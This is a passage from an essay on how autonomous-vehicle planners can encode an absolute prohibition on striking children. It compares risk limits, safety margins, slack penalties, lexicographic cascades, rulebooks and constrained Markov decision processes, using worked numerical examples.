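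A more serious problem is that the car can change its speed at every planning step. At 50 km/h it takes 7.2 seconds to pass the vans, or 72 steps of 0.1 seconds each. If every step is a separate choice, each carries a risk of only about 1 in 720,000, and the car is allowed to pass at 50 km/h. Tarsney says that he has no worked-out account of how to separate one choice from the next, and that this may be fatal to his proposal.

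Tarsney also argues against absolutism in small steps. He starts by assuming that a person may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. If so, the same person may presumably take that risk a thousand times, then take all thousand risks at once by pressing a single button, and then press the button when the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die. In the last step, the person also learns their names. An absolutist could stop the argument early by giving each person a lifetime "moral risk budget", but Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk forbidden to another who has used up the budget.

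A manufacturer that approves a million passes at 30 km/h is already close to the final case in this argument, because it knows that about ten children will be struck, but not which ones.

A more sophisticated limit would not help. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach considers rules that judge an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. He proves that any such rule that permits some risks and absolutely forbids others will sometimes treat a series of acts differently from a morally equivalent single act. This holds even if the rule limits the expected harm or its variance instead of the probability. He argues that absolutists have other options, and notes that an absolute rule may compare an act with its alternatives, for instance by forbidding any act that fails to minimise wrongdoing. Like the two-part utilities, a rule that minimised the risk of a strike would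 make the car wait every time.

### Rounding the expected number of strikes

Barrington's agent keeps small probabilities in the calculation but rounds the expected weight of its duty violations to the nearest multiple of some number n before considering ordinary expected value. Anything below half of n rounds to zero, so n has to be 1 in 25,000 to put the cut-off at 1 in 50,000 strikes.

The risks of passing at 30 km/h, passing at 15 km/h and waiting all round to zero, but the risk of passing at 50 km/h does not. The car then compares the three tied options by expected value, which still counts a child's death as a great loss. This gives the same result as combining a chance constraint with a finite loss for a child's death.

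Rounding has the advantage of taking account of how many people are in danger. Suppose the car has a 1 in 60,000 chance of hitting a group of 30 children. A limit of 1 in 50,000 on the probability ignores this risk, but the expected number of strikes is 1 in 2,000, which does not round to zero. Rounding also stops negligible differences in risk from deciding the route. Risks of 1 in 12,000 and 1.0001 in 12,000 round to the same value, so the car may take the quicker route. If two risks fall on either side of a rounding boundary, however, a tiny difference still decides the route, and Barrington accepts this as part of being an absolutist.

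The risk from each of three passes at 30 km/h would round to zero, so rounding does not by itself solve the skier problem. Barrington addresses this in a footnote about an agent that splits one certain killing into many acts, each with a small risk. He suggests making n smaller after each risky act, so that the agent is allowed less risk the next time.

On the street, this would make the car slow down after one or two passes at 30 km/h. If the allowance were never renewed, the car would eventually be forbidden even to wait. Barrington's answer is the kind of risk budget that Tarsney finds implausible for people. It is less implausible for a car, because the allowance can be reset every trip or every year, though someone has to choose how often.

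### Turning a probability into a distance

A solver needs an inequality it can check for a planned trajectory. It cannot use the probability of a strike directly, so designers usually convert the limit on that probability into a safety margin.

Suppose a child is standing in plain view at the kerb. The car plans to pass with a gap of m metres, but its estimate of the child's position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 20 cm. The car hits the child if the error is larger than the gap and in the wrong direction. For a normal distribution, the chance of this is at most 1 in 50,000 if

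m ≥ 4.11·σ,

which gives a gap of 82 cm. The number 4.11 comes from a table of the normal distribution. This is an ordinary hard constraint on the planned path, and the solver treats it like any other.

The margin depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution. Large sensor errors can be more common than a normal distribution predicts. If the programmer knows only the average error (here zero) and the standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound that holds for every distribution with those values. The margin then rises from 4.11 standard deviations to √49,999, or about 224, and the car has to stay 45 m from the child. The entire difference between 82 cm and 45 m comes from an assumption about large errors, which are so rare that the programmer will have seen few of them.

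The 82 cm margin also covers only one moment. If a plan has 30 steps, the car could hit the child at any of them. By Boole's inequality, the probability of a strike at some step is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the steps. The programmer can therefore divide the limit of 1 in 50,000 among the steps. An equal division gives each step 1 in 1.5 million and raises the margin to 97 cm. If the programmer gives nearly all of the limit to the three steps at which the car is level with the child, 87 cm is enough.

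Adding the probabilities overstates the risk when the errors at different steps are related. A car that estimates that a child is 20 cm farther away than they are will usually make the same mistake a tenth of a second later. If the error and the planned gap are the same at every step, the risk of the whole plan equals the risk of one step. Dividing the limit equally among 30 steps then holds the plan's risk to one-thirtieth of the limit.

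Replanning has the opposite effect. If the car makes a new plan ten times a second and each plan receives the full budget, the risks it actually takes can add up to more than 1 in 50,000 during a single pass. The program has to subtract the risk already taken from each new plan's budget, as Barrington suggests doing over a much longer timescale.

The calculation for a hidden child is different because the uncertain quantity is the child's running speed. Suppose that on 1 pass in 2,000 a child runs out in front of the car. To keep the risk of a strike at 1 in 50,000, the car may fail to stop for at most 1 such child in 25. The programmer therefore plans for the running speed that only 1 in 25 of these children exceed. If that speed is 3 m/s and the gap beside the vans is 3 m, the earlier formula v ≤ 2a·(g/u − t) gives a maximum speed of 29 km/h for the car.

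Under worst-case prediction, the car plans for the fastest child instead of one at the 96th percentile of speed. If the fastest child runs at 5 m/s, the limit on the same street drops to 6 km/h, and if that child runs at 6 m/s, the car must not pass at all. But the programmer needs no probabilities, and the car never violates the prohibition as long as no child is faster than assumed and the brakes work.

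People in plain view can also bring such a car to a standstill. A pedestrian who might walk in any direction at 2 m/s could be anywhere within 6 m after three seconds. If the car plans three seconds ahead and avoids every place a pedestrian might reach, people standing on the pavement will block an ordinary street. Requiring only that the car can always stop in time makes it less cautious.

### A planner with a maximum acceptable risk

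Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a risk limit into a trajectory planner that aims to distribute risk fairly among road users. The planner combines five principles: minimising the overall risk, prioritising the worst-off, treating people equally, accounting for responsibility, and respecting a maximum acceptable risk. These principles call for both a constraint, which is the natural way to express a maximum, and a cost function that includes the overall risk.

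According to a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), the team tested about 2,000 critical scenarios on various types of street in regions such as Europe, the United States and China. The tests were simulations. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, published by the university's Institute for Ethics in AI (IEAI), reports that cyclists and other vulnerable road users faced higher risks from a "selfish" algorithm than from the ethical one. This result supports including other people's risk in the planning, but it does not separate the effect of the maximum from that of the other four principles.

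A follow-up study, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023), examines the limit itself and applies it to the choice of manoeuvre as well as to the trajectory. In a simulation of 2,000 scenarios, lower limits could reduce the risk in trajectory planning. A lower limit could also increase risk, because a car that avoids a slightly risky lane change might stop in fast traffic, where the danger is greater. If the limit is so low that no trajectory satisfies it, the car has to use another rule. Simulations can show where lowering the limit stops helping, but they can't determine how much risk the people outside the car should have to accept.

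### Who sets the limit, and over what unit

A limit of 1 in 50,000 is ambiguous unless we specify what it applies to. The table shows what the limit permits in the running example, assuming the risk is spread evenly over each pass and a car makes ten passes a day.

| Unit for the limit | Fastest permitted behaviour | Expected strikes per million passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth of a second | 50 km/h | 100 |
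| Single pass | 30 km/h | 10 |
| Trip past ten rows of vans | One row at 30 km/h, nine at 15 km/h | 1.9 |
| One car's year | None, since even waiting exceeds the limit | – |

The unit of driving to which the risk limit applies therefore matters as much as the limit itself. Manufacturers can easily abuse a short unit by dividing a drive more finely. A long unit reflects the harm people suffer, but it needs a higher limit. For a fleet, it makes more sense to limit the expected number of strikes than the probability of at least one.

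A fleet of 1,000 cars that together make 3.65 million passes a year would strike about 37 children a year at 30 km/h and about four at 15 km/h. A limit of five a year would keep the cars at 15 km/h on nearly every pass. If the company doubled its fleet, the cars would strike about seven children a year even at 15 km/h, so some would have to wait. A limit per pass or per kilometre would avoid this waiting, but the number of children struck would then grow with the fleet.

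It seems best to set the limit per fleet-year, the figure the public can judge, and enforce it per manoeuvre, since the car can only control what it does next. Engineers would divide the yearly figure by the expected number of manoeuvres, then allow more risk for those where caution has the greatest drawbacks. A separate yearly limit for each person would protect children who live on the busiest routes.

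A manufacturer should not set the yearly figure by itself, because its customers save the time while other people's children bear the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A public authority can check this for pedestrians as well as passengers, for example by comparing a child's yearly risk from automated cars with the risk from the human drivers those cars replace.

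Contractualists, who ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about when to make that comparison. Some consider each person's prospects in advance. If automated cars make every child safer than human drivers did, no parent has much reason to object beforehand. Others consider what actually happens to people. On that view, the parents of a child struck at 30 km/h can object that the car could have driven at 15 km/h, which would have delayed its passengers by 12 seconds.

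## Choosing an action when every action breaks a rule

A limit on risk still allows some collisions, so a car will eventually be unable to obey the prohibition. Suppose it is passing parked vans at 9.3 m/s, the fastest speed at which it can stop within 10 m of visible road. A child runs out between two vans 4 m ahead, and there is no room to steer around the child. The car travels 2.8 m during its 0.3-second reaction time. It then brakes at 6 m/s² over the remaining 1.2 m and hits the child at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h).

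Braking is still worthwhile, because it removes about a sixth of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. But neither encoding makes the car brake. Under a hard constraint, no combination of steering and braking satisfies the inequality, so the problem is infeasible and the solver returns an error instead of a plan. Under infinite disutility, hitting the child at 8.5 m/s and at 9.3 m/s are both worth −∞, so full braking ranks no higher than no braking.

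### Keeping a way to stop

The best remedy is to avoid situations in which every action breaks a rule. The predictive safety filter is designed to do this by accepting only plans that end in a safe state. If a plan ends at a standstill, then after taking its first step the vehicle can follow the remaining steps and stay stopped for one more. The planner therefore always has at least one permitted plan, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility.

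The reasoning assumes that people move as the planner predicted. Suppose the vans stand 2.15 m from the car's path and the programmer planned for children who run out at 2 m/s. The speed limit derived earlier for hidden children is then exactly 9.3 m/s. A child running at 5 m/s crosses the gap in 0.43 seconds, about the time the car takes to travel 4 m. The car has no valid stopping plan once this child appears, even though it had one at every earlier step.

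*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a planner may find no trajectory that satisfies every rule. Other road users may break traffic rules, the car's own rules may be too restrictive, or the planner's assumptions may be wrong. A programmer can loosen rules that are too strict. Assuming that a child could run out from behind a van at the fastest imaginable speed would remove one wrong assumption, but the car could then hardly pass a row of vans. Any car that drives at a useful speed therefore needs instructions for when every action breaks a rule.

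### A fixed emergency manoeuvre

The simplest instruction is to brake as hard as possible in lane whenever the solver finds no plan. It needs no further optimisation, and engineers can test it thoroughly in advance. With the child 4 m ahead and no room to steer, it is also the best the car can do.

Absolute prohibitions work less well when there are several of them. Suppose a child is 8 m ahead, the oncoming lane is empty, and the car must not hit a pedestrian or cross the centre line. To miss the child, the car has to move 0.6 m left, but it is only 0.2 m from the line, so it would cross by 0.4 m. After reacting, it has about half a second to steer, which is enough. If it brakes in its lane, it hits the child at 4.9 m/s (18 km/h).

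If both rules are hard constraints, this problem has no feasible solution either, so the car falls back on emergency braking and hits a child it could have missed by driving 40 cm over a painted line.

Halder and colleagues therefore put the fixed manoeuvre last. A normal planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If it fails, a repair step may try to correct the trajectory, and if that also fails, another planner searches for the trajectory that breaks the rules least. A safety operator or an automated check then approves or rejects that trajectory, and a rejection triggers a fail-safe manoeuvre that should at least avoid a collision. On the street of vans, the check would have to be automatic, since no operator can approve a swerve in under a second. Even then, a fail-safe manoeuvre cannot avoid the collision when the child is 4 m ahead.

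### Slack for several rules

A planner can find the swerve if each rule has its own slack variable and weight. If the car moves y metres to the left, it overlaps the child by 0.6 − y metres while y is below 0.6, and crosses the line by y − 0.2 metres once y exceeds 0.2. This example gives overlap the weight w₁ and crossing the weight w₂, and ignores all other costs.

With linear penalties, each centimetre the car moves beyond the line removes a centimetre of overlap and adds a centimetre of crossing, so the car moves the full 0.6 m whenever the overlap weight w₁ is greater than the crossing weight w₂. With squared penalties, the car stops where moving slightly further would increase the crossing penalty by as much as it reduces the overlap penalty, which leaves an overlap of 0.4·w₂/(w₁ + w₂) metres.

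| w₁ : w₂ | Overlap left by linear penalties | Overlap left by squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 40 cm | 27 cm |
| 2 : 1 | 0 | 13 cm |
| 10 : 1 | 0 | 3.6 cm |
| 1,000 : 1 | 0 | 0.4 mm |

A programmer can make up for the remaining overlap by requiring some clearance from the child, so that the shortfall only reduces that clearance. But the programmer then has to know how large the shortfall can get, which depends on the weights, on how far the car must cross the line, and, in a full planner, on every other cost.

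### Does slack bring consequentialism back?

Softening a collision constraint with slack variables makes the car compare collisions by how bad they are, much as a consequentialist would. Gerdes and Thornton accept this result. Whether an absolutist should object to this depends on whether the car could have kept the rule.

The car cannot avoid hitting a child 4 m ahead, so the prohibition forbids every available action equally and gives no guidance on how hard to brake. Someone who can no longer keep a promise to arrive at noon should still try to arrive at five past rather than at midnight, and can do so while still believing that promises are binding. Likewise, an absolutist can add the rule that a car which cannot avoid hitting someone should hit them as gently as possible. Braking in lane reduces the impact without shifting harm to anyone else.

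The absolutist has a valid objection when reducing the total harm requires hitting somebody else. If the slack adds up the harm to all pedestrians, the car will steer into one bystander to avoid hitting two people in its path. Two-part utilities led to the same swerve, and a separate, higher-ranked rule against steering into people fixes the problem in both cases.

Slack is harder to defend when the car could have obeyed the prohibition. If the weight is too small, or the penalty is squared, the car gives up a little of the child's safety to ride more smoothly or obey a minor traffic rule. An absolute prohibition forbids this trade, which can't be excused on the grounds that a collision was unavoidable. So the weights, more than the slack, make the planner consequentialist again. A planner can keep the slack without weighting the rules against each other if it handles them one at a time.

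### Minimising the worst kind of violation first

A cascade solves several optimisation problems in order of priority. For the two rules on the street of vans, it has three stages:

1. Among all the plans the car can physically carry out, find the smallest possible overlap with the child.
2. Among the plans that achieve this overlap, find the smallest possible crossing of the centre line.
3. Among the plans that achieve both, choose the one with the lowest ordinary cost, such as the smoothest steering.

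The smallest possible overlap is zero, which requires the car to move at least 0.6 m. Of the plans that do this, the best ones cross the line by 0.4 m, and the last stage picks the smoothest of them. If the car can keep both rules, the smallest violations are zero and the cascade gives the same plan as two hard constraints. If a collision is certain and the first stage measures impact speed, the car brakes. The cascade therefore always returns an answer, provided the solver finishes each stage.

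A cascade is also as sensitive as two-part utilities to tiny differences in how badly an action breaks the top rule. A car using one would drive 3 m into the oncoming lane to reduce the speed at which it hits the child from 4.901 m/s to 4.900 m/s.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) turned ranking by priority into a general way of specifying how a car should behave. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, and wrote that its cars used the method. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that gives a violation score to every possible course of events, including the movements of other road users. The score is zero if the car kept the rule and positive otherwise.

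By design, rulebooks have no concept of infeasibility. Even if every possible outcome is terrible, the ranking identifies one that is no worse than the others. The two-rule case matches one of the rulebook examples, in which a car crosses a double line to avoid a collision because it is going too fast to stop behind an obstacle.

Censi and colleagues focus on how a rule should score a violation, and they too prefer graded scores to a yes-or-no test. For a speed limit, they suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

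The choice of score can change what the car does. Suppose the child is again 8 m ahead, but a parked lorry now leaves room to move only 0.3 m to the left. A rule that scores overlap makes the car steer left and hit the child at 9.3 m/s with a smaller part of its front. A rule that scores energy makes the car brake and hit the child at 4.9 m/s, with about 28 per cent of its original kinetic energy. The energy score is clearly better here, though neither score changes the priority of the collision rule.

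A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less severely. In one example, a car approaches an obstacle and can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or swing out over the lane boundary. The rule against getting stuck ranks highest. The rules on staying in lane and keeping clear of obstacles rank below it but aren't ranked against each other. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and the developer chooses between the other two. If every rule has its own place in a single ranking, outcomes are compared lexicographically, which a cascade can do.

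Censi and colleagues also prove that three kinds of changes never reverse a rulebook's existing strict preferences: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank (for example into a weighted sum), and adding a rule below all the others. A top-ranked prohibition therefore has some of a hard constraint's protection against later changes to the program. For example, developers can add a comfort rule at the bottom without making the car less careful about children, which they could not guarantee if they added a comfort term to a weighted sum.

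A ranked rulebook can be consequentialist or deontological, because its rules can score the car's own conduct as well as outcomes. Censi and colleagues describe a car that must hit either an object in its lane or an oncoming vehicle. They give avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. This resembles the deontologist's distinction between doing and allowing harm, but it can protect the manufacturer more than the people on the street. If the object were a child who had run out and was legally at fault, the car would hit the child rather than an oncoming car with seat belts and airbags. Censi and colleagues say that nationwide regulations based on public debate should ideally set the priorities, which seems essential when the ranking depends on fault.

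### A controller with four tiers

Two 2026 simulation studies by researchers at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, show what happens when engineers try to make a vehicle follow a rulebook many times a second.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) groups nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The controller plans 3 seconds ahead in 30 steps and replans ten times a second. All the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each step, for a total of 120. The objective adds the squares of these variables, weighted by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

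In this controller, only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. Collision avoidance is a soft constraint in the top tier, so the controller contains no absolute prohibition. The paper describes the weights as a bias towards the right priorities, not a guarantee, because a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. For example, planning to go 10 cm beyond the limit at the road edge carries a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.1², or one million, the same as exceeding the speed limit by 3.2 m/s (about 11 km/h). These trade-offs also depend on the units, since the collision rule measures its violation in square metres and the road-edge rule in metres.

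The controller uses squared penalties, even though linear ones can be exact, because the squared version made its solver much more reliable. Of 28,131 solves, 163 (0.58 per cent, or about one per scenario) failed or missed the required accuracy, and the controller braked gently instead. Each solve had a time limit of 90 milliseconds. About 12 per cent reached the limit and returned an unfinished plan, and the slowest solve took 104 milliseconds. Some unfinished plans were physically impossible, in one case by 15.5 m. The controller therefore takes only the first command and uses the vehicle model to work out where that command would take the vehicle.

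The tests used 150 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, with simulated drivers who reacted to the car. On 16 safety and regulatory rules that do not depend on copying the recorded human driver, the controller complied 93.6 per cent of the time on average. A replay of the human's driving scored 93.7 per cent, and two simpler planners scored 91.8 and 91.5. These figures are averages over time and rules, so they are weak evidence of how the controller behaves in the rare moments when every action breaks a rule. Despite the similar averages, the controller did 2.9 percentage points worse than the human at staying on drivable surfaces and 2.3 points worse at keeping to the speed limit, mostly in the hardest scenarios.

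The better evidence for ranking comes from changing the weights. Giving all four tiers the same moderate weight increased the shortfall against the human on those 16 rules from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points, and giving every tier the top weight of 100 million increased it to 1.03 points. Raising every penalty therefore does not help, because a heavier penalty on discomfort competes with the heavier penalty on collisions.

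For a prohibition on endangering children, other limitations matter more than these scores. The controller predicts that everyone will keep their current velocity, so it predicts that a child standing at the kerb will stay there. It has no term for yielding at crosswalks. The simulator also gives it everyone's exact position, which a real car has to estimate with its sensors.

### When one weighted sum is enough

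A cascade avoids these trade-offs, but it has to solve one problem for each tier and another for the ordinary cost. In a companion paper on penalty weights, Hajieghrary and colleagues work out when a single weighted sum gives the same plan. Let z* be the cascade's plan, J the ordinary cost, and V₁ and V₂ the violations of the two rules. The weights work if no other plan z has a lower total:

J(z) + w₁·V₁(z) + w₂·V₂(z) ≥ J(z*) + w₁·V₁(z*) + w₂·V₂(z*).

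For convex problems with linear penalties and constraints, the weights that pass this test form a region with flat sides. Solving a linear program quickly shows whether given weights are in that region.

They illustrate the result with a small problem. A planner chooses two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 10, to make 2a + b as large as possible. The higher-ranked rule requires a + b ≤ 8, and the lower-ranked rule requires a ≤ 3. The cascade chooses a = 3 and b = 5. Raising b by one would gain one point and break the higher rule by one unit. Raising a by one and lowering b by one would also gain one point, but break the lower rule by one unit. Weights of 1 or more on each rule are therefore enough, and they can be equal. In the two-rule street case, the rules conflict, so w₁ has to be larger than w₂, but a factor of two works as well as a factor of a thousand.

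Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated suitable weights for 11 types of driving situation with three tiers (safety, law and comfort). In nine of them, the weights were roughly equal or in a ratio of about 2 : 1 : 1, which contradicts the usual advice to make each tier's weight far larger than the next. In the other two, the safety weight had to be far larger than the rest, by factors of 168 and about 1,500. They also tested the conventional weights of 1,000, 100 and 10. In two situations the comfort weight needed to be at least 89, so the conventional weights produced the wrong plan even though they ranked the tiers correctly.

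Their proof that squared penalties are not exact at any finite weight also covers the four-tier controller's penalties. In their simulations, switching from linear to squared penalties clearly increased discomfort, but its effect on compliance with the safety rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

Even with linear penalties, weights that work at one moment soon stop working. The researchers recorded planning problems every 2.5 seconds in 14 types of situation, and no single set of weights worked at every recorded moment in any of them. Weights calculated for one moment worked at another in 85 of 219 comparisons. The researchers then examined every planning step, a tenth of a second apart, in one recording of a car following a slow vehicle. Only 9 of 82 sets of weights still worked at the next step, and none lasted beyond three steps. The weights seem to fail because the limits that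 restrict the car keep changing, as they did between almost every pair of steps in that recording. One recording is weak evidence of exactly how long weights last, but the wider sample also shows that a programmer cannot choose them once and rely on them.

An alternative is to run the cascade every time. In the nuPlan simulator, it did better than a baseline without tiers in 12 of 16 scenarios. The baseline car overlapped another vehicle in seven scenarios, and the cascade eliminated the overlap in six of them and greatly reduced it in the seventh. Comfort became much worse, as expected from a strict ranking. But the cascade took a median of 10.85 seconds to make each plan, against 1.14 seconds for a single weighted sum, and the car needs a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Both programs were unoptimised prototypes, but the cascade would have to become about a hundred times faster.

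As a compromise, Hajieghrary and colleagues use the weighted sum and switch to the cascade when a quick check suggests that the weights have stopped working. The check caught only 55 per cent of the failures, yet it triggered the cascade on 35 per cent of steps, above the 20 per cent ceiling they had set before the tests. The median time per plan was 6.1 seconds.

None of this shows which method would protect the child better. In the comparison over 16 scenarios, neither the cascade nor the single weighted sum broke the rule on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, so the simulations never included a case in which that rule had to be broken.

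### Packing the ranking into one number

Other planners encode the ranking in a single score by limiting how much each rule can contribute. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) reward a plan mainly for which rules it satisfies, and satisfying a rule earns more than satisfying all the lower-ranked rules together. With two rules, the collision rule is worth about 4 points and the line rule about 2. Swerving scores about 4 and braking in lane about 2, so the car swerves.

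The degree of violation only decides between plans that satisfy the same rules, so the car can choose the more harmful plan when a collision is certain. Suppose it can hit the child at 8 m/s in its own lane or at 2 m/s after crossing the line. Both plans break the collision rule, so neither earns that rule's 4 points. Staying in lane still earns 2 points for the line rule, so the car stays in lane and hits the child at 8 m/s. A cascade that minimised impact speed would select the plan that crosses the line.

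Halder and colleagues avoid this by having the planner round each violation to a level. They write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay in lane" or "eventually return to the lane". The logic also provides a measure of how far a trajectory satisfies or breaks each rule. The planner combines the levels into one whole number, with the most important rule's level in the leading digits.

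Suppose that both the collision rule and the line rule have levels from 0 to 3. The score is then

4 × collision level + line level.

Each collision level adds 4 points and each crossing level adds 1. The worst crossing scores 3 and the mildest collision scores 4, so no crossing can outweigh a collision. If hitting the child at 4.9 m/s is level 2 and crossing the line by 0.4 m is level 1, braking in lane scores 8 and swerving scores 1. The factor of 4 depends only on the number of levels, so unlike Torc's weights it stays valid on any road. A single number can represent this ranking only because there are finitely many levels. Halder and colleagues note that a single number generally can't represent a lexicographic ranking of continuous violations.

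Rounding removes the excessive sensitivity of the cascade, since impacts at 4.900 and 4.901 m/s usually fall in the same level. But it can also hide differences that matter, for example if the top collision level covers every impact above 5 m/s. With the child 4 m ahead, the car hits the child at 8.5 m/s if it brakes and at 9.3 m/s if it doesn't, so the two plans tie on the collision rule. If a lower-ranked rule penalises harsh braking, the car doesn't brake. This is the same mistake as with infinite disutility, or a worse one, because the lower-ranked rule now settles the tie in favour of the faster impact. The programmer can prevent this by using narrow levels up to the highest speed the car can reach.

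In 10,000 simple test problems with eight ranked rules, Halder and colleagues found that more levels brought the result closer to the exact lexicographic one. Adding levels makes the numbers larger but does not add optimisation problems, whereas each extra rule in a cascade adds one.

The score changes in jumps, so a gradient-based solver cannot use it. Their planner instead simulates hundreds of random variations on a sequence of commands, moves towards those with the best scores and repeats the search with smaller variations. Because the number of samples is limited, it may miss the best plan. Any plan that avoids the child scores better than every plan that doesn't, but the car can choose such a plan only if the search samples one.

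## Keeping the prohibition in policies planned or learned over many steps

The planners described so far look a few seconds ahead and then plan again. But whether a car has to pass the parked vans depends on a turn it took minutes earlier. A car that learns to drive by practice may not solve any optimisation problem while driving, because it has already learned what to do. In both cases the programmer needs a policy, and the prohibition has to hold for everything the policy makes the car do.

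### Markov decision processes

Planning and learning programs usually represent such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- states s, such as the car's position and speed and what it can see
- actions a, such as passing the vans at 30 km/h
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- rewards R(s, a), the utility gained or lost in one step, such as minus the seconds of delay

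The probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the car reached it. The value V(s) of a state is the expected total reward from there on if the car always takes the best action:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)].

The discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count slightly less. When the probabilities are known, a planner can use value iteration, which starts with an initial estimate of every state's value, updates it by computing the right-hand side, and repeats until the values settle.

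In reinforcement learning, the program doesn't know the probabilities and learns from the rewards it receives. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows each action. After each attempt it replaces the estimate with

(1 − α) · old estimate + α · (reward + γ · best estimate in the next state),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning.

If a strike has a reward of −∞, passing the vans is worth −∞ at every speed, as in the one-step calculation. The equation then carries this value back to earlier states. If every route from the previous junction has some risk of a strike, the junction is worth −∞ too, and so is the road before it. Discounting doesn't help, because −∞ multiplied by any positive discount factor is still −∞. A state keeps a finite value only if some policy starting there makes a strike impossible. A car in a locked garage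 may meet this condition, but few cars on a road do.

A program that learns from experience also chooses 50 km/h until its first strike at that speed, because it has recorded no harm there, like a planner that simulates too few futures. That strike sets the program's estimate for 50 km/h to −∞, and no later experience can raise it. Further practice corrects the program's choice only by reducing every estimate to −∞, at which point it cannot rank its options.

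### States with no safe exit

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) studies planning for agents that must reach a goal but may enter a dead end, a state from which they can no longer reach it. If the agent can avoid dead ends from its starting point, giving them an infinite cost works, because a suitable search excludes them. But every plan for climbing Mount Everest carries some chance of a fatal accident, so an infinite cost for dead ends gives every plan the same infinite expected cost.

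One remedy is a finite penalty D for reaching a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues also let the agent give up and accept the penalty D whenever carrying on would be at least as bad. This suits their example of somebody who might miss a concert in another city, but it suits a car less well, because a car about to hit a child still has to brake and cannot give up.

Their other remedy has the agent first maximise its chance of reaching the goal, then minimise the expected cost of the trips that succeed. They prove that the two remedies select the same policies once the penalty D exceeds some finite threshold. Below that threshold, actions with very different risks can have the same expected cost. Suppose one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and has an even chance of a dead end. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3.

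For the vans, if waiting has its 1 in 100 million risk, the threshold is about 43.6 million seconds. If the pavement stays busy for a day, the threshold rises to about 87 billion seconds, or nearly 2,800 years. Like the weight of an exact penalty, D can replace infinity in a fixed model but may fail when the model changes. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D. In their tests, which included driving problems from a planning competition, a penalty of 500 was always enough, and the finite version ran at least ten times faster than the ranked one.

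When policies are ranked first by their chance of completing the trip, a car that hits a child and a car that waits forever rank equally, because neither arrives. This puts the trip ahead of the child's safety, since the car will accept a 1 in a million risk of hitting a child to avoid waiting forever. If the programmer instead minimises the chance of hitting a child before anything else, the car never leaves its garage. Somebody has to decide that the trip is worth some risk before either ranking gives a usable policy.

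### A limit that applies only on average

A constrained Markov decision process makes that decision with a budget. Each action has a cost c(s, a), here the probability that it leads directly to a strike, and the expected total cost must not exceed κ. If the planner knows the probabilities, it can solve the problem as a linear programme, in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. The unknowns are μ(s, a), the expected number of times the car takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The planner maximises

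Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to

- Σ μ(s′, a) over all a = d(s′) + γ · Σ μ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a), for every state s′
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action
- Σ μ(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ κ (the budget)

Here d(s′) is the probability that the car starts in s′. The first constraint ensures that the car is in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The planner recovers the policy by dividing each μ(s, a) by the sum of μ over all actions in s, which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

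Those probabilities create a trap. On the street of vans there is only one decision, so the μ values are shares of passes. Suppose the average risk may not exceed 1 in 50,000. Driving at 30 km/h every time uses only half of that budget, and the programme spends the rest on faster passes. If the car drives at 50 km/h on a share q of its passes and at 30 km/h on the others, it reaches the limit when

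q/10,000 + (1 − q)/100,000 = 1/50,000,

which gives q = 1/9. The mean delay falls from 4.8 to 4.27 seconds. To save about half a second on average, the car exposes children on one pass in nine to five times the limit. The chance constraint described earlier used the same figure, but it applied to each pass and ruled out 50 km/h.

Learning programs often enforce the budget through a multiplier λ, a price per expected strike. The program learns to maximise its reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts the price as it goes:

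λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − κ)),

where C is the measured cost and η is a small step size. On the street, the car does best at 50 km/h when λ is below about 53,000 seconds and at 30 km/h when it is above. Each round at 50 km/h raises λ by 0.00008·η, and each round at 30 km/h lowers it by 0.00001·η. The price therefore hovers around 53,000 seconds, with eight slow rounds for every fast one. The program has found the same mixture, and has priced a child's life at less than 15 hours of delay.

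This calculation also assumes that the program has the correct value of C. At the limit, a strike happens once in 50,000 passes, so a program that counted strikes would need about five million simulated passes to estimate the rate to within 10 per cent.

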